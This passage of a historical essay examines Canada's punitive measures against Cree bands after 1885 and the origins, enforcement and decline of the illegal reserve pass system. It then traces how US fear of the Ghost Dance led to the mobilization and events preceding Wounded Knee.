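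| Money and food | Stop treaty payments to rebels (5); make everyone work for every pound of food (14) | The government withheld payments for several years. Dewdney had demanded work for most rations since 1879. |
| Guns | Disarm rebels, but lend shotguns back to northern hunters (6) | Dewdney used the army to disarm the Cree. |
| Horses | Sell rebels' horses and buy cattle or other necessities (15) | The authorities seized some horses, and Reed had others branded. |
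| Band unity | Break up or move Big Bear's band (9); merge or dissolve two small bands (10); strike Métis members off the lists of rebel bands (11) | Big Bear's band scattered. One of the two small bands kept a separate existence. |
| Movement | Let no rebel leave a reserve without a pass (7) | Reed introduced passes that year without a law. |

Two other recommendations concerned rewards for loyal people (1 and 13). The summary marks number 12 as not applicable.

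Reed thought carefully about the capacity to resist when he proposed a rule on guns. People north of the North Saskatchewan River lived mainly by hunting, so without guns they would starve or need to be fed. Reed proposed that the government keep their rifles but return their shotguns, branded as government property, and list who had them. Shotguns are much less useful than rifles for fighting at a distance. Even so, the loss of weapons badly undermined people's ability to hunt, according to the University of Saskatchewan.

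Horses posed a similar problem because men could ride them to hunt or to fight. Tobias writes that Dewdney used the army to confiscate Cree horses and carts. The army cannot have taken every horse, because that summer Reed wrote in a letter reprinted by the Government of Canada (1974) that the best time for taking the rebels' horses had passed. He decided instead to brand the horses and forbid their owners to ride them off the reserve without permission, which cost the government less and avoided a confrontation.

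The treaty payments were five dollars a person each year. Reed complained that people had wasted much of the money on useless things. Canada withheld the payments from Beardy's and Okemasis's people between 1885 and 1888, whether or not they had fought. In 2015 the Tribunal ruled that this broke the treaty and that the Crown had no legal authority to withhold the money.

Breaking up bands had mixed results. Big Bear's people scattered to other reserves, and Thompson writes that nobody has re-formed the band since. Reed wanted One Arrow's band to join Beardy's and give up its land, but One Arrow First Nation took part in the Tribunal case under its own name. Another First Nation acted for the Chakastaypasin band, which Reed had wanted to dissolve.

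### Loyal and disloyal bands

All of this required officials to decide who had rebelled. The government declared that 28 bands had taken part. Stonechild doubts this, because Métis fighters had coerced some bands, circumstances had drawn in others, and officials had misread absence from a reserve as support for Riel.

Officials sometimes labelled bands disloyal to make an example of them. In late May an Indian agent named McDonald wrote to Dewdney about four bands at File Hills, far to the south-east of the fighting, where someone had killed government oxen for meat. McDonald believed that the bands would have gone to war if officials had treated them harshly before the battle of Batoche. Now that the battle was over, he argued that "an example should or must be made", and the best one he could think of was to treat all four bands as having been disloyal. A few days later Dewdney endorsed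 his proposal to depose the chiefs and headmen.

Okemasis had even less reason to expect the label, because in 1884 Reed had arranged for the government to depose a chief he disliked and appoint Okemasis. A year later, Reed listed Okemasis's band as disloyal.

Loyal bands kept their treaty payments and their guns. Reed recommended that the government treat them as before and give some token of appreciation to three chiefs, Mistawasis, Ahtahkakoop and James Seenum. But their earlier treatment had been poor. Some years before, Dewdney had reported that Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop, whom he described as among "our best Indians", were angry about the lack of food and farming help.

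Several of the new restrictions also applied to loyal people. During the fighting, Dewdney had stationed troops on reserves in the south to intimidate the chief Piapot and his neighbours, who had not rebelled. Reed had proposed passes only for rebels, but Macdonald wrote beside the recommendation that loyal bands should have them too, "& the advantage of the changes pressed upon them". He admitted that the government could not legally punish anyone who ignored the pass system.

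Reed's effort to abolish band government expanded in the same way. His fourth recommendation applied only to bands that had broken the treaty, but the University of Saskatchewan's *Memo Recommends Abolishment of Tribal System* describes abolition as his aim for every band, loyal or disloyal. After he succeeded Dewdney as commissioner in 1888, he pursued this aim on a large scale through severalty, a policy that divided reserves into individual plots.

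Barron emphasizes that officials included the loyal bands to turn people into farmers, keep them out of towns and reassure settlers. Officials also had a political motive, because Dewdney's main fear before the rising had been a united Cree demand for new treaties. By 1884 Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop had come to share the other chiefs' complaints, and despite their loyalty in the war they could still join such a movement.

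### The incentive to stay peaceful

A government that wants peace should make sure peaceful people do better than those who fight. Suppose a band loses *R* if officials class it as disloyal and a smaller amount, *r*, if they class it as loyal, and that officials wrongly class a peaceful band as disloyal with probability *p*. A band that fights can expect to lose *R*. Staying peaceful saves a band (1 − *p*)(*R* − *r*) on average.

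With invented numbers, if *R* is 10, *r* is 2 and officials make no mistakes, peace is worth 8. If the government restricts loyal bands more, raising *r* to 6, and wrongly punishes one peaceful band in four, peace is worth only 3. Canada moved toward both after 1885. It imposed new restrictions on loyal bands, and in cases like File Hills its officials were willing to call a band disloyal to frighten others.

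Staying at peace still gave chiefs some protection. Mistawasis and Ahtahkakoop stayed out of prison and kept their positions. After the hangings at Battleford, no Cree chief could have thought war was as safe as peace.

The incentives were worse for leaders who tried to restrain angry followers. Big Bear stayed with his band after Frog Lake and prevented a massacre at Fort Pitt, and a jury convicted him for staying. Poundmaker had passed information about other chiefs to the police before the rising and counselled restraint during it. A chief who knew of these cases might reasonably have left at the first sign of trouble, although an armed band would be more dangerous without its moderate leader.

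No second rising followed, but this is weak evidence that the punishments persuaded anyone not to fight. The Cree had lost guns, horses and their main leaders, so most of them could not have fought again even if they had wanted to.

Loyal bands also lost influence over officials, though this was not a formal punishment. Niemi-Bohun (2016) finds that between 1876 and 1884 the government's fear of losing control gave the peoples of Treaty 6 some influence over how officials carried out policy. Dewdney's larger rations in February 1885 are an example. After the military victory, officials could constrain them more effectively. A chief like Mistawasis had never threatened the government with war, but he had probably benefited from its fear that others might fight.

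## Where did the pass system come from, and how well did it work?

From 1885, First Nations people on much of the Canadian prairie needed a written pass to leave their reserves, although no law required one. An Indian agent or a government farm instructor signed the pass, which stated why the holder was leaving and for how long. The Provincial Archives of Saskatchewan's *The Reserve Pass System and Its Impact on Treaty Relationships* reproduces several passes from the Duck Lake agency. Seepawpakao got one in 1889 to pick berries, Espanas in 1890 to visit aunts at Battleford and Fort Pitt, and Nah tow wee kee new in 1892 to run in a foot race.

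According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Pass System in Canada*, some people had to travel a long way to the agent's house to get a pass, and if he was away they could only wait or go home. If the police caught someone without a pass, they arrested him and took him back to his reserve. Leaving without a pass was not an offence, so officials who wanted to punish him had to charge him with something else, usually vagrancy or trespassing on another reserve. His agent could also stop his rations.

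In *Study of Passes for Indians to Leave their Reserves*, written for the Canadian government, Bennett (1974) found evidence of passes in the areas of Treaties 4, 6 and 7, which cover much of present-day Saskatchewan and Alberta. It is not clear that every agency there used them.

### Permits before the fighting

Officials had wanted to limit First Nations people's movement for several years before 1885. Smith (2009), in *Liberalism, Surveillance, and Resistance*, traces the idea to the North-West Mounted Police, the federal force on the prairies. In the late 1870s the police worried that First Nations hunters who crossed the border for buffalo and horses might bring the American army into Canada in pursuit. In April 1882 the Canadian cabinet decided to propose that both countries issue permits for crossing. The same year the police commissioner, A.G. Irvine, urged agents to stop large groups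 from leaving their reserves.

By 1883 officials were also worried about First Nations people in and near towns. Vankoughnet, the deputy head of Indian Affairs, complained about First Nations women camping near settlements and suggested that the police make the owner of any tepee show a permit from the local agent. In May 1884 Inspector Samuel Steele reported that he had already arranged such permits at Calgary, which the agent would grant "sparingly". Two weeks later Irvine learned that Macdonald wanted officers to remove people from towns at their own discretion, but that the government did not want a permit system.

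Irvine did not want a pass system either. In his report for 1884 he argued that it would be close to a breach of faith, because the promise of free travel had helped persuade the Blackfoot to sign Treaty 7 in 1877. He did not object to his officers sending people home when they saw fit, and they kept using the vagrancy law to do so.

### Dewdney's notice and Reed's passes

On 6 May 1885, after setbacks at Fish Creek and Cut Knife, General Middleton asked Dewdney to proclaim that the army would treat anyone found off a reserve as a rebel. The University of Saskatchewan's *Middleton Requests Indians be Confined to Reserves* explains that Middleton hoped to fight only the Métis at Batoche and avoid a wider war. Dewdney replied that he had no power to do this. Instead, he issued a notice telling "good and loyal Indians" to stay on their reserves, where the soldiers would protect them. Anyone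 who left without written permission risked arrest on suspicion of being a rebel.

Like the American rule about permits, the notice let soldiers infer a person's intentions from his location. This made some sense in a war, when a patrol might have no other way to tell a hunter from a fighter. Dewdney seems to have thought that the notice was no longer justified once the fighting ended. On 23 June he told an agent that most of the hostile bands had surrendered and that he saw no good in publicizing the notice further. He wrote that it would be "futile" to try to confine people to their reserves when no law could punish them for leaving.

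Less than eight weeks later, his assistant, Hayter Reed, was doing it anyway. On 16 August Reed wrote from Battleford that he was letting nobody leave a reserve without a pass and had the police out every day sending people back. He admitted that this was "hardly supportable by any legal enactment" but thought common sense and the general good justified it. Vankoughnet had forwarded Reed's memorandum to Macdonald only two days before, and Macdonald did not answer until October.

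By then the plan had grown to require everyone to carry passes, which Vankoughnet wanted and Macdonald approved. Macdonald admitted that the government could not punish people for leaving, and wrote that officials should not insist if anyone resisted on the grounds of treaty rights. People could therefore lawfully refuse to follow the rule, but to do so they had to know their rights and be willing to argue with a policeman.

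In October 1886 Reed sent the agents books of printed passes. He told them to note on the front of a pass if the holder's conduct during the rebellion had been unsatisfactory, so that the police would know.

### Did the fighting cause the pass system?

Historians have disagreed about where the pass system came from since the 1980s. In Barron's summary, Sarah Carter traced it to Middleton's letter of May 1885, while John Jennings traced it to the border policy of 1882 and thought the rising only made an existing policy of repression more blatant. Barron accepts that officials had discussed passes before the fighting, but he holds Reed mostly responsible, because Reed started the system locally without waiting for a decision from Ottawa.

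Reed had been frustrated by people's travels since 1881, when he was the agent at Battleford. People left their reserves because of rumours that the buffalo had returned, or that soldiers were coming to take them all prisoner. During one hunting season, only four men and a few women fit to work in the fields remained on one reserve. Reed paid treaty money only on people's home reserves and withheld food from habitual travellers, but neither measure worked. Passes gave him another way to keep people on their farms.

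Fear of another war was probably not the main reason for the passes. Reed began the system after the last important chief had surrendered, and it soon covered the peoples of Treaty 7, none of whom had fought. He recommended passes to avoid trouble with white settlers and to catch petty thieves. Carter adds an economic motive, since immigration to the prairies had almost stopped in 1885 and the government needed to reassure settlers.

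On the other hand, Macdonald turned down a permit system in 1884 but called one highly desirable in 1885. Without the fighting, officers like Steele would probably have kept running their own local permits, but it is hard to see why Macdonald would have changed his mind so soon. Most likely, officials already wanted the restriction, and the rising made them willing to break a treaty promise to get it. Reed's superiors could now say that disloyal bands had forfeited their treaty rights, although this did not explain why loyal bands needed passes.

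Smith thinks it matters less who had the idea than why settlers and officials accepted it so readily and even saw it as a kindness. Reed, for example, claimed that passes protected people by keeping them out of towns, where whites would exploit and corrupt them.

### Why enforcement failed

At first the police mostly cooperated. In 1888 Irvine's successor, Lawrence Herchmer, telegraphed his officers at Battleford to arrest everyone without a pass. Those who would not leave the area were to be tried as vagrants. Some police were stricter than the agents. One senior officer thought the agent near Calgary was too generous, and ordered his men to send people back "pass or no pass".

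But many people simply left. The agent for the Kainai, a Blackfoot nation also known as the Blood, reported in 1889 that the Kainai knew no law confined them to their reserve. Steele, who now commanded the Macleod district, complained in 1891 that few of his men spoke enough Blackfoot to order anyone home, and that people could be "very obtuse" when it suited them. He doubted that refusing passes or stopping rations would keep people on their reserves, and he thought travellers who set out without food were more likely to kill a rancher's cow. He suggested that agents give travellers rations, but Reed rejected the idea because more people would then ask to travel.

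In May 1892 a large party of Tsuu T'ina left their reserve near Calgary to visit the Piikani, another Blackfoot nation. The police escorted about 150 of them home in a line two miles long. The Tsuu T'ina then went to the police to complain about their agent and ask for leave to travel, but the inspector asked the agent what he wanted done and sent them home again. Reed let them travel once they had finished the spring farm work.

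Nobody fought the escort, but the episode made Herchmer fear that things might "get ugly" if Indian Affairs asked him to force back a large group of Kainai. He admitted he had always known that forcing people back was illegal. Judges and government lawyers confirmed that year that the pass system was illegal. In May 1893 Herchmer issued a circular telling his men to stop sending people back to their reserves without legal grounds.

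Reed was angry, mainly about the publicity. In June he wrote that it would be better not to ask people to go home, since asking only drew attention to the fact that the police could not force them to. He had hoped to keep First Nations people from learning of the order, but newspapers had already reported it. The University of Saskatchewan's *Introduction of Pass System* states that Reed fought the police in court and won, but neither Barron nor Smith mentions a court case in describing the quarrel.

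The government could have tried to make passes legal. Dewdney had suggested legislation in 1885, and in 1893 Thomas Daly, the minister responsible for Indian Affairs, argued that a clause in Treaty 7 already let the government regulate travel. He told Reed to draft the regulations, but none followed, and Smith could not find out why.

Barron thinks the police turned against the system because they would lose the respect of First Nations people by enforcing it illegally. Smith argues instead that they were willing to enforce passes but could not do so as thoroughly as they wanted. Both explanations fit what an officer in Regina wrote in 1896. He warned that if someone resisted an illegal arrest, his men would have no legal protection and their prestige would suffer badly. Reed had made much the same point in 1893, writing that people who resisted would "have the law on their side". Fear of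 violence, which had helped bring in the passes, also made the police reluctant to enforce them.

Some settlers also had reasons to want First Nations people off their reserves. In 1901 the police comptroller, Fred White, explained that townspeople welcomed them when they had money to spend, that farmers liked to have a family or two camped nearby to work for them, and that white men had occasionally defended their legal right to be there. Employers had even more influence in British Columbia, where Indian Affairs never introduced a general pass system. In 1889 an agent on the coast had the police stop six women from boarding a steamer to Victoria. The men with them then refused to sail, and the steamship company complained about the lost fares. The agent's superiors gently told him to use moral persuasion in future. Officials there also thought passes impractical because many bands lived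 too far from an agent, and canneries depended on workers who could travel.

### Keeping track of people

Reed kept using passes after he lost the support of the police. In 1893 he told the minister that agents often had to issue them reluctantly to people who would leave anyway, since this would at least preserve the appearance of control and "a knowledge of their movements". Passes became much easier to get. In 1900 a group of northern Cree visited the Blackfoot on a seventy-five-day pass that covered the whole summer.

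Barron treats this as a fundamental change, from confining people to monitoring them. It was certainly a large change in practice, since Reed gave up the part of the plan that needed force. But he kept the monitoring, which mostly required paperwork and which he had wanted from the beginning. In his original recommendation, he argued that knowing each person's movements would discourage theft because the authorities could catch thieves more easily.

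A government worried about an uprising has good reason to want records of who has gone where. They can reveal an unusual gathering, and they may spare officials from assuming the worst when a camp is empty. In July 1894, during rumours of unrest, the commissioner's office told agents to find out why any visitors had come, even those with passes. From 1903 agents also had to describe on the back of a pass any horses the holder was taking to the United States, so that customs officers could recognize them on the way back.

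But the records covered only people who asked for a pass, and the reasons people gave could be false. In 1902 the Kainai agent complained that some of his people regularly visited the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana without getting a pass. In 1921 another official complained that people got passes to see sick relatives and then went to dances. Someone planning a revolt could presumably also have left without a pass or given a false reason to get one.

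### Laws against ceremonies

Officials disliked the dances partly because the Sun dance, a summer ceremony of the Plains peoples that Reed called the thirst dance, drew people from many reserves during an important part of the farming season. Elders also used it to teach the young, which worked against the aims of the government's schools. Reed complained that old men's stories of their brave deeds affected young men like cheap adventure novels. Officials also disliked large gatherings in general, which many settlers saw as a threat.

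Passes were a poor way to stop a Sun dance. In 1902 an agent refused to let people from One Arrow's reserve go to a dance in Montana, and a policeman reported that "they went just the same". Unlike Reed, Parliament could make parts of the ceremonies illegal, and it did. An 1884 amendment to the Indian Act, the main law governing First Nations, had banned ceremonies in which people gave away their property. Parliament had aimed it at the potlatch, a gift-giving ceremony on the Pacific coast, but officials sometimes used it on the prairies. In 1895 Parliament also banned ceremonies that involved wounding or mutilation, including a rite in which some Sun dancers pierced their flesh.

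According to the text that Bennett reprints, a further measure in the Indian Act of 1906 forbade First Nations people in the western provinces and the territories to take part in a dance outside their own reserve, or to appear in a show or stampede in traditional dress without official consent. The penalty was up to twenty-five dollars, a month in prison, or both. Barron describes the measure more broadly, as a general ban on dancing. Bennett found no other provision in the Act that was meant to keep people on their reserves, and they could legally leave to hunt or visit relatives.

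The police could enforce these laws without worrying about their legal position, but people still resisted. On Poor Man's Reserve in 1902, an agent had a group tried for illegal dancing, and they received suspended sentences. They cornered the agent immediately afterwards, and one of them apparently threatened his life. The next day he told them they could dance as much as they liked, provided they did not give away any property and the farm instructor watched.

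Officials gave little weight to whether a ceremony was peaceful. The Canadian form of the Ghost Dance, which reached Saskatchewan in the early 1890s, was non-militant, but officials still considered it a troublesome outside influence. In 1904, rumours alarmed them that a deaf boy on Gordon's Reserve had foretold the end of the world for white people and the return of the buffalo. Although such a prophecy didn't arm anyone, it might have united people around a hope that the government wanted them to give up.

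### How much harm did it do?

Barron calls the pass system ineffectual and concludes that it never became as repressive as officials intended. A South African commission came to study it in 1902, nine years after the police officially stopped enforcing it. Canada never put its passes into law, so Barron doubts that they controlled people nearly as tightly as South Africa's did.

Smith disagrees, arguing that passes worked alongside vagrancy charges, trespass rules and withheld food, so that officials could turn to another method when one failed. He calls the pass system "entirely effective" as part of that combination, especially for surveillance. This seems too strong, given how often the Kainai came and went as they pleased, but he is right that the police circular of 1893 did not end the pressure. In 1896 Herchmer was still telling his men to "use all possible pressure" to persuade people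 to go home. A family facing several armed policemen might have taken such persuasion as an order.

More recent work also suggests that passes had a greater effect than Barron thought. Storey (2022), in *The Pass System in Practice*, examines four cases from the Treaty 4 area and finds that officials applied passes indiscriminately and disrupted First Nations' governments as well as individual travel. He thinks many people may have mostly complied with the system and resisted it most strongly when officials tried to suppress Cree ceremonies.

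Passes did some of their worst damage to families. In 1889 Indian Affairs told agents that parents could not visit their children at industrial schools, a type of residential school, without a pass naming everyone in the party. Agents took the visitors off the reserve's ration list while they were away. A week later the department limited these passes to one every three months, with an extra one if a child was sick. Officials thought visits unsettled the children, and parents sometimes took a child home without permission. One surviving pass stub from that year is for John Constant's visit to his children. *About the Documentary*, a summary of Alex Williams's 2015 film *The Pass System*, draws on elders' testimony that the system kept parents away from their children altogether.

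Farmers lost income too. They needed a pass to take their produce to market and a separate permit to sell it, and crops could spoil while they waited for either. Even before the pass books arrived, an agent in the Treaty 4 area reported that people were very careful to get passes if they wanted to earn a little money in nearby Broadview.

Barron mostly measures whether passes stopped people who were determined to leave, and his evidence that they often did not is convincing. The elders and Storey also consider people who obeyed. Barron relied largely on police and agency files, which are much better evidence about people who tried to leave than about those who obeyed. An officer who turned back a party of riders would write a report, but a mother who stayed at home because she expected the agent to refuse her would leave no trace in his files. The government also destroyed some records before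 anyone recognized their historical value, according to the Toronto Star's *Ottawa Acknowledges Some Records of Pass System Were Destroyed* (2016).

A rule that officials cannot enforce probably restricts cautious and cooperative people most. The Kainai who ignored their agent saw their relatives in Montana, while a parent who followed the rules could visit a healthy child only four times a year. If the passes were meant to prevent another rising, they restricted many of the people least likely to join one.

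### When did it end?

No law created the pass system, so there was no law to repeal, and historians give different dates for its end. Bennett found pass stubs from Battleford dated as late as 1918, and interviewed two officials who remembered passes in Alberta in the 1930s. One recalled a mid-1930s circular telling agents to stop issuing passes and destroy any they had left, but Bennett could not find a copy.

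Barron is cautious about the later dates because by the 1920s some agents were calling passes "permits", a word that normally meant permits to sell produce. An elder from the James Smith reserve told an interviewer that passes ended there in the 1930s, after a visitor used his pass to charge a car repair to Indian Affairs. Barron thinks the document must have been a sales permit. But at least one agency was still issuing passes in 1934. The Saskatchewan archives hold passes from Duck Lake with that date, including one that let George Yahyahkeekoot go hunting and trapping.

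By then some people were openly disregarding them. AMMSA's *Indian Act permit control culture* says that the Cree activist John Tootoosis travelled between reserves without a pass in the 1930s to tell people about their treaty rights, and that some passes were still in use in the early 1940s. The University of Saskatchewan and the documentary's makers both say the system lasted more than sixty years, which would put its end after 1945, but the latest document Smith cites is from 1941.

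That year an inspector in Alberta told a conference in Montana that he issued permits to people who wanted to visit other reserves. His superiors asked him to explain, then told every agent on the prairies that nothing in the Indian Act prevented anyone from leaving a reserve. That July Harold McGill, the head of Indian Affairs, wrote a letter that the Provincial Archives of Saskatchewan (2022) now gives to schoolchildren to study. In it he wrote that the pass system was illegal and had never been government policy. Reed had more or less admitted in 1885 that it was illegal, but McGill's second claim is hard to reconcile with Macdonald's written approval.

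## How did fear of the Ghost Dance lead to Wounded Knee?

Canadian officials who disliked the Sun dance used passes, fines and short jail terms against it. In 1890 the United States responded to the Ghost Dance, a new dance among the Lakota, by mobilizing nearly a quarter of its army. On 28 December a group of Lakota surrendered to soldiers without a fight. The next day, beside Wounded Knee Creek in South Dakota, shooting started while the soldiers were searching them for their last guns. The soldiers killed between 130 and 300 people, many of them women and children.

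### What Wovoka taught

The Ghost Dance began with Wovoka, a Paiute ranch hand in Nevada whom whites knew as Jack Wilson. He said he had gone up to heaven when the sun died, probably during the eclipse of 1 January 1889. He taught that the dead would soon return to a renewed earth where nobody would be sick or old, and that until then people should behave well and dance in a circle for several nights at a time.

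In *The Ghost-dance religion and the Sioux outbreak of 1890* (1896), the ethnologist James Mooney printed a written version of Wovoka's message that a Cheyenne follower had given him. In it, Wovoka told people not to fight, tell lies or refuse to work for whites. Wovoka dictated it in August 1891, eight months after Wounded Knee, when he had good reason to sound harmless. But Porcupine, a Cheyenne visitor, gave an American officer a similar account in June 1890, before the government had sent any troops. According to Porcupine, Wovoka said that fighting was bad and that whites and Indians were to be one people.

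In other accounts, whites would die. One Paiute man told an army captain that a flood would drown them. In the Lakota version, a landslide would smother them in the spring of 1891 and the buffalo would come back. Lakota dancers also wore painted shirts that they believed no bullet could pierce. Wovoka denied any responsibility for the shirts, and the southern Cheyenne and Arapaho refused to dance in them because they thought the Lakota had repurposed them for war.

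On 31 October 1890 the Lakota leader Short Bull told a crowd near Pine Ridge that if soldiers surrounded them, some of the soldiers would drop dead and the rest would sink into the earth, and the crowd could then do as they liked with the soldiers. In *The promises they heard He had made*, Estreicher reads such speeches as predictions of what God would do to the whites, with no instruction to attack anyone. Dancers in every tribe left their weapons outside the circle, which fits this reading. Still, a government that controlled people partly through their fear of its guns had some reason to worry when they lost that fear.

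### Hunger on the Lakota reservations

In 1889 a federal commission got the Lakota to sign away about 11 million acres, half the land they had left. People at several agencies asked whether signing would affect their rations, and the commissioners promised that it would not. The government then cut the yearly beef supply at Pine Ridge from five million pounds to four million.

McDermott (1990), in *Wounded Knee*, reprints a warning that inspector Frank Armstrong sent to Washington in April 1890. Armstrong found that people at Pine Ridge had killed more than three times as many of their own cattle as the year before, which would set back their herds by at least two years. He expected trouble unless the government did something to restore trust.

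People received even less beef than the official figures suggest, because agents bought cattle in November and counted them at their autumn weight all winter. Captain J. H. Hurst, who inspected supplies at the Cheyenne River reservation, reported that a steer weighing 1,200 pounds in the fall might weigh barely 600 by April.

The Lakota could not make up the difference by farming. The commissioners had kept everyone at Pine Ridge away from their farms for a month in the summer of 1889, and cattle got into the fields and ate the crops. Drought destroyed the next year's harvest. Measles, influenza and whooping cough spread through the camps, and William Hare, the Episcopal bishop among the Lakota, reported that physicians believed many of the sick had died more from lack of food than from disease.

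Thomas Morgan, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, denied that the cuts had caused extreme suffering. He pointed out that a new census at Rosebud, the reservation next to Pine Ridge, had found far fewer people than the agency was issuing rations for. But Hare, Hurst and General Nelson Miles, who commanded the army in the region, all reported hunger. Morgan himself thought it especially unwise to cut food just after promising not to.

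The cuts also discredited the Lakota who had cooperated. American Horse, a Pine Ridge leader, had signed the land agreement and got 580 others to sign it. In November 1890 he told his agent that the commissioners had led people to expect full sacks of food, but that their sacks were empty. He believed that opponents of the agreement had started the Ghost Dance to draw people away from leaders like him.

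### Letters and trains

News of Wovoka reached Pine Ridge largely by mail. William Selwyn, a Sioux who ran the post office there, read people's letters aloud to them. In 1889, many letters about a new messiah began to arrive from Utah, Wyoming, Montana and Oklahoma. That autumn, several chiefs sent delegates west to investigate. Two of the delegates, Short Bull and Kicking Bear, became the main preachers of the dance after they returned the following spring.

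Much of the journey was by rail. Porcupine, who made a similar trip, said the railways carried him without charge. When an agent in Idaho asked why he had no pass, he replied that his own agent would not give him one. The Idaho agent then wrote five passes for the chiefs of Porcupine's party and others who wanted to go. Mooney thought the movement would probably have died within a year without former pupils of the government's boarding schools, which were supposed to separate young people from such ceremonies. These former pupils wrote the letters and interpreted for the delegates.

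Selwyn told the Pine Ridge agent, Colonel Gallagher, about the delegates' return, and Gallagher locked up three of them for two days. They refused to answer his questions, and the dance began anyway. According to Native American Networks, an agent in Indian Territory asked permission to read all his reservation's mail. Some agents let people visit Wovoka because they expected the visitors to come home disappointed. Others sent telegrams asking their colleagues to keep people at home, but about 3,000 people from several tribes still gathered in Indian Territory that September.

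Officials wanted to cut these connections partly because they could not tell what people were using them to communicate. Lakota leaders kept much of the movement secret from whites, who then suspected the worst. Visits between reservations also spread the dance. General Thomas Ruger thought that dancing on the Cheyenne River reservation would have stopped if people from Pine Ridge and Rosebud had stayed away. Like Dewdney in Canada, American officials saw scattered peoples forming ties that an agent on a single reservation could not control. Those ties could have been useful in a revolt, even if nobody was planning one.

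### The decision to send troops

Charles Hyde, a land dealer in Pierre, South Dakota, gave the first warning of a revolt in May 1890, when he wrote to the Secretary of the Interior that the Sioux were secretly planning an outbreak. His source seems to have been a young man from Pine Ridge who was at school in Pierre and wrote to relatives at home. The Indian Office asked its agents about the warning, and all replied that there was no danger. They expected the excitement to fade when the prophecy failed. James McLaughlin, the veteran agent at the Standing Rock reservation, wrote that nobody need feel uneasy about the Lakota if the government treated them justly.

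Efforts to stop the dance led to the first confrontations. In August Gallagher took police to a gathering of about 2,000 people at Pine Ridge and ordered the crowd to go home. Several men aimed their guns at him and said they would defend their religion with their lives, so he left. At Rosebud the next month, people heard a false rumour that soldiers had come to attack them. Everyone near the agency fled and got ready to fight, and the agent had some difficulty persuading them that there were no soldiers.

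Gallagher resigned, and in October D. F. Royer took his place. Royer had no experience of such work, and the Lakota soon named him Young Man Afraid of Indians. Within days he suggested that the government call out the army. Miles visited Pine Ridge, listened to him, and thought the excitement would die out by itself. Royer disagreed, and on 30 October he asked for 600 or 700 soldiers. On 15 November he telegraphed that the Indians were "wild and crazy" and that he needed at least a thousand.

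On 13 November, President Benjamin Harrison made the army responsible for preventing an outbreak, and he wanted a force large enough to impress the Lakota. Royer sent his famous telegram two days later, so it could not have caused that decision, though his earlier letters probably contributed to it.

Nearly 3,000 soldiers were soon in Lakota country. The whole mobilization involved more than 5,000 soldiers and was the largest between the Civil War and the Spanish-American War, according to History Nebraska's summary of an article by the historian Jerome Greene. The historian Jeffrey Ostler, cited by Native American Networks, estimates that 4,000 to 5,000 of about 18,000 Lakota had some involvement in the dance. Mooney thought hardly more than 700 fighting men took part in the disturbances that followed.

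Newspapers printed sensational reports of battles, and frightened settlers asked for protection. Bishop Hare complained that some of the supposed experts in the papers owned building lots near the reservations, which would be easier to sell if the Lakota were gone.

When the troops reached Pine Ridge and Rosebud around 20 November, many Lakota fled from them, including about 1,800 from Rosebud. Turning Hawk, a Pine Ridge man who opposed the dance, later told Morgan that they kept hearing that the soldiers would take all their guns and horses. Some 3,000 people eventually gathered in the Bad Lands, a stretch of rough country northwest of the Pine Ridge agency. On the way they wrecked other Lakota families' houses and took much of the government's cattle herd, but they did not attack settlers. Mooney calls these people "hostiles" throughout his book, but he concludes that they fled in a panic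 that the army had caused.

### The killing of Sitting Bull

Sitting Bull, who had led people into exile in Canada after the Little Bighorn, held Ghost Dances at his camp on the Standing Rock reservation. McLaughlin had wanted him removed since June, long before the dance reached his camp, because he led the opposition to nearly everything the government wanted. Mooney was sure that Sitting Bull was plotting something, citing a report that he had broken his peace pipe and said he wanted to fight and die. However, in November Sitting Bull also offered to go to Nevada with McLaughlin, question Wovoka and let the result settle the matter, but McLaughlin declined.

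McLaughlin did not think the arrest was urgent. He wanted to wait for cold weather and use Indian police, and he got the army to call off an attempt by the showman Buffalo Bill Cody. When the army ordered the arrest on 12 December, McLaughlin and the local commander chose the 20th, when most of Sitting Bull's followers would be away collecting rations. But on the 14th they learned that Sitting Bull had asked permission to visit Pine Ridge and had horses ready in case McLaughlin refused. They moved the arrest to the next morning to stop him from leaving the reservation.

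Forty-three police and volunteers reached Sitting Bull's house at dawn. He agreed to go with them, then changed his mind as a crowd gathered, and called for help. One of his followers shot Lieutenant Bull Head, who shot Sitting Bull while falling, and another policeman shot Sitting Bull in the head. The fight killed six policemen and eight people on the other side, including Sitting Bull's seventeen-year-old son.

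Some of Sitting Bull's followers fled south. Lieutenant H. E. Hale rode out to meet them without troops, and the next day he brought Captain Hurst. Hurst gave them beef and tobacco before discussing anything, then asked them to surrender their arms and come to Fort Bennett. He warned that joining another band would mean their destruction. They talked it over until midnight, handed in some guns and left with him in the morning. The army had similar success with Hump, a leader the civil agents considered too dangerous to approach. It sent Captain E. P. Ewers, who had been in charge of Hump's people for seven years. Hump brought his people in at once and enlisted as an army scout.

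### Big Foot's surrender

Thirty-eight of the fugitives from Standing Rock found shelter with Big Foot, a leader on the Cheyenne River reservation. Big Foot told Colonel Edwin Sumner, the officer watching his camp, that they were relatives who had arrived hungry and nearly naked, and that anyone with a heart would have taken them in. Sumner believed Big Foot was trying to keep the peace. On 21 December, Sumner's troops brought in 333 people. He did not try to disarm them because they had followed every order.

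The next day they reached their own village, and the women and children were cold and did not want to go further. Big Foot said he would go wherever Sumner wanted, but that his people were now at home, where the government had told them to stay. Sumner planned to bring his whole force to move them. According to the interpreter, a local man Sumner sent ahead told them soldiers would shoot anyone who refused. They also heard that a second column of troops was coming up the river. On 23 December Big Foot's people fled south towards Pine Ridge. They rode through one pasture full of horses and cattle without taking any.

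Major Samuel Whitside intercepted them on the 28th. Big Foot, who had pneumonia, raised a white flag and asked to talk. Whitside demanded unconditional surrender, and Big Foot agreed. The band camped beside Wounded Knee Creek, and Colonel James Forsyth arrived with reinforcements. By morning, 470 soldiers and scouts with four rapid-firing Hotchkiss guns surrounded the camp of roughly 350 people, 106 of them fighting men by Miles's count.

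The campaign was nearly over. The last groups had left their refuge in the Bad Lands and were close to Pine Ridge, where they meant to surrender. Miles intended to send Big Foot's people home or move them out of the area until things were calmer.

### The search for guns

Forsyth wanted to disarm the band before marching it to the railway. Shortly after eight he had the men sit in front of the troops, then sent them to their tents in groups to fetch their guns. The first twenty men came back with two guns. Forsyth moved soldiers to within ten yards of the seated men and sent others to search the tents. They turned over beds, drove some of the women outside and found about forty rifles, most of them old. A medicine man named Yellow Bird walked among the men, blowing a whistle and telling them in Lakota that their shirts would stop bullets. Soldiers then began to search the men.

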